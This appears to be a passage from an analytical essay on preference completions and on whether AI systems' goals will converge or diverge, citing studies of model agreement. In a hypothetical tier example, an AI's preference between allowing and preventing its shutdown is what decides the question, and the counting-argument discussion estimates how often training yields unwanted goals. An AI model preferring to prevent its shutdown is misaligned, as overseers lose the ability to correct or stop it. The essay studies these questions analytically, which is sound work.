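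A count of completions doesn't show how likely each one is. If the agent placing one option among a hundred others uses repeated halving, its most likely completion is twice as likely as its least likely. The ratio is about 9 if it settles random pairs, and 2⁹⁹ if it fills the ranks from the top. The difference between number and probability also explains much of the dispute over *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If unwanted goals outnumber wanted ones by 99 to 1, but training makes each wanted goal a thousand times as likely as each unwanted one, the system gets an unwanted goal about 9 per cent of the time. Arguing for a higher or lower figure requires arguing about which goals training makes more likely.

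With a limit on r, a large count does guarantee some spread. If every weight p lies between a and ra, then (p − a)(ra − p) can't be negative. Summing this product over all N completions and choosing the a that allows the most agreement shows that the agreement probability is at most (r + 1)²/(4rN). With 2²⁰ completions (about a million), the chance that two independent systems agree is at most about 1 in 347,000 if r = 10, and 1 in 4,200 if r = 1,000. The effective number is at least one divided by the agreement probability, so it is at least about 347,000 in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

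### Many completions, small differences

Two systems that almost never reach the same completion may still disagree about very little. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) distinguishes the number of types in a population, how evenly the population is spread over them, and how different the types are. A completion count measures only the number of types. Limiting r adds information about evenness, but we need the ranking distance to measure how different the completions are.

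One agent might sort forty options into twenty ranked tiers of two, without ranking the two options within any tier. Another might rank ten jobs and ten cities separately, without comparing any job with any city.

| | Twenty tiers of two | Two lists of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Completion count | 1,048,576 | 184,756 |
| Pairs of options | 780 | 190 |
| Unranked pairs | 20 | 100 |
| Greatest distance between two completions | 20 | 100 |
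| Average distance, equal weights | 10 | 19 |
| Greatest average distance under any weights | 10 | 50 |

The agent with tiers has a million completions, nearly six times as many as the agent with two lists, but any two of them agree on at least 97 per cent of the pairs. The agent with two lists could rank all the jobs first or all the cities first, and these two rankings disagree on more than half of the pairs. If it chose between only these two rankings, with equal odds, its effective number would be 2 and its average distance would be 50. That is five times the largest average distance possible for the agent with tiers.

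*Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (McDiarmid, Penman and Iliopoulos, 2018) explains why tiers of two produce such large counts. A preference with i unranked pairs has at most 2ⁱ completions, and it reaches that maximum when the pairs don't constrain one another, as in separate tiers. In the two lists, most of the pairs do constrain one another. For example, ranking the worst job above the best city settles all 100 pairs.

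A preference with fewer open pairs can have more completions. McDiarmid and colleagues compare two preferences over six options. The first consists of two separate ranked lists of three, with nine open pairs and 20 completions. The second has a clear best, a clear worst and four unranked options in between, with six open pairs and 24 completions.

For both agents in the table, the greatest distance equals the number of unranked pairs, because two completions can put all of those pairs in opposite orders. This isn't always possible. The assistant that likes honest, kind and brief replies, but hasn't weighed these features against each other, has nine unranked pairs among its eight replies. Three of them compare a reply that has one feature with the reply that has the other two. A ranking can place the single-feature reply higher in at most one of these three pairs, so two rankings can't disagree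 about all three, and the greatest distance is eight. Brightwell and Massow (2008) prove in *Diametral Pairs of Linear Extensions* that finding the greatest distance is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The number of unranked pairs is easy to find and is always an upper limit.

The effective number can also count similar types as partly the same, as in Leinster and Cobbold's version, which *How to partition diversity* (2014) describes. In one form, it equals one divided by the average similarity of two independent draws. If we define the similarity of two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order, this number can range from 1 to 2. With equal weights, it is 1.01 for the agent with tiers and 1.11 for the agent with two lists. A stricter definition of similarity would give higher numbers, so the forecaster has to decide which differences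 to count.

### A few pairs can carry the stakes

Ranking distance counts every pair equally, so one disagreement can look like hundreds. *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy, 1998) gives an example with 25 action films and 25 dramas. A single preference for action films over dramas settles 625 of the 1,225 pairs. Two viewers who agree about the films within each genre but disagree about which genre is better are therefore more than half the maximum distance apart.

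The opposite error is more worrying for AI systems. Suppose one of the agent's twenty tiers contains "allow a shutdown" and "prevent a shutdown", while the other nineteen concern the wording of greetings. Two systems that disagree only about the shutdown differ on one of 780 pairs of options. Two systems that disagree about every greeting are nineteen times as far apart, but their disagreement wouldn't matter to anyone. For a question about shutdown, there are only two relevant orders, and the probability of each matters rather than the total number of completions.

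*LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports a real case in which rankings agreed closely overall but differed seriously on a few comparisons. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing for different settings, such as a news article, a school essay or a video script. The correlation between a model's rankings in any two settings averaged 0.96. But in the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other three. Those six comparisons are about half a per cent of the 1,225 pairs among 50 outcomes, so an average over all pairs could easily hide the change.

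### Predicting one system, and agreement between systems

As with the two murders, an observer's uncertainty about one system doesn't tell us whether different systems will disagree. Whether copies of one model agree is a separate question. The table shows three ways systems could reach one of 1,024 completions, assuming the observer has no idea which are favoured.

| How systems reach a completion | Chance of guessing one system's goal | Chance that separately trained systems agree | Chance that copies of one model agree |
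|---|---|---|---|
| All systems reach the same one | 1 in 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| Each training run leads to a random one, which all copies share | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 |
| Each copy reaches a random one | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |

Copies that follow the same path can therefore agree perfectly on a goal that nobody could have predicted. An observer who examines one copy learns the goals of all the others if the copies share a goal, but learns much less if each copy settles its preferences separately.

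Two copies of a randomly chosen model will agree at least as often as two models from separate training runs, if all the runs come from the same population and the copies' remaining differences are independent. This is because the average of the squares of several probabilities is never less than the square of their average. How much more often copies agree has to be measured, and the evidence so far is about particular choices rather than consolidated goals.

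In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. They asked each model about each case ten times, which is much like asking ten copies of it once each. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the cases. The 25 participating doctors were much more divided, with a median entropy of 0.86 bits per case, or an effective number of 1.8 answers out of a possible 2.

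But different models had different priorities. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to patient autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm and fairness. They found no significant difference between how much the models varied and how much the doctors varied. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy a weight of 6 to 13 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the doctors as a group. A hospital that used one model for every patient would get consistent advice, but another model might have given it quite different advice.

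Copies of a model can make the same choice even when they would do better to randomize. In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two actions. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so the best strategy is to randomize. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured how often two copies of a model chose the same action when given the same prompt. In a role where ideal players would match half the time, copies of Qwen3.8 27B that reasoned before choosing matched 99 per cent of the time. When given a randomizer, they matched 50 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the prizes. Without one, the copies seem to have agreed because similar reasoning led them to the same answer.

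Copies of one model can also diverge as they reason. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that copies generate their reasoning partly at random, so they may come to different beliefs from the same prompt. In tests on two models, one copy's reasoning and choices usually still helped to predict another's, which suggests that the copies tested were neither identical nor independent.

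Separately trained models are not fully independent either. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared which sentences models and human readers picked out of a text. On a scale where perfect agreement is 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 against a second run of itself. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from different companies, scored 0.26 against each other. Two models from 2024 scored 0.06 against each other, and two from 2026 scored 0.18. On this task, models from different companies can agree almost as much as two runs of one model, the opposite of the pattern in the medical cases.

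Models also make some of the same mistakes. On a multiple-choice test with three wrong answers per question, two models that both erred at random would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement among wrong answers, especially when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. The sum of squared probabilities equals the chance of agreement only when the draws are independent. If a common source such as shared training data pushes both systems the same way, they will agree more often than a weighting based on the observer's uncertainty would suggest.

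### Systems that start from different preferences

A completion count covers only one starting preference, so it leaves out any spread that comes from systems starting with different preferences. As with training recipes, the population's entropy is the entropy within groups of systems that share a starting preference plus the entropy between those groups. Van Dam explains that the two parts multiply instead of adding when they are expressed as effective numbers.

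Suppose half the systems prefer A+ to A, the other half prefer A to A+, and neither half has ranked B. Each starting preference has three completions, and the two lists don't overlap. With equal weights, the effective number for the population is 3 × 2 = 6. If instead all systems with the same starting preference reach the same completion, the effective number is 1 × 2 = 2. Now suppose a thousand systems each start with a different full ranking. Each has a completion count of one, and anyone who knows its starting preference can predict its completion perfectly, but the population has an effective number of 1,000.

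Two systems that have settled different preferences can still reach the same completion. If one has settled only A over B and the other only B over C, both could end with A ≻ B ≻ C. But if two systems have settled even one pair in opposite ways, and both keep their judgments, they can't reach the same completion.

Ha and Haddawy propose measuring the distance between two people's partly known preferences as a range, from the distance between their closest completions to the distance between their furthest. If the known preferences are the same, the range starts at zero, because the two people might turn out to agree on everything. If they rank k pairs of options in opposite ways, it starts at k or higher. Existing disagreements can therefore guarantee divergence however the completions are weighted, while the number of possible completions never does.

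### A checklist

A small count shows that systems will end up close together if:

- they start from the same preference, and measurements of that preference hold up under different wordings and in different settings;
- they fill every gap and keep every judgment they have already settled;
- they don't add options or change the concepts that define the existing ones.

A large count shows that they will probably end up apart only if those conditions hold and:

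- something about training or the revision path limits how unequal the weights can be, as when the utilities are independent draws from one distribution;
- the systems settle their open pairs independently, which copies of one model may not do;
- the completions differ on many pairs, or on the few that matter for the decision at hand.
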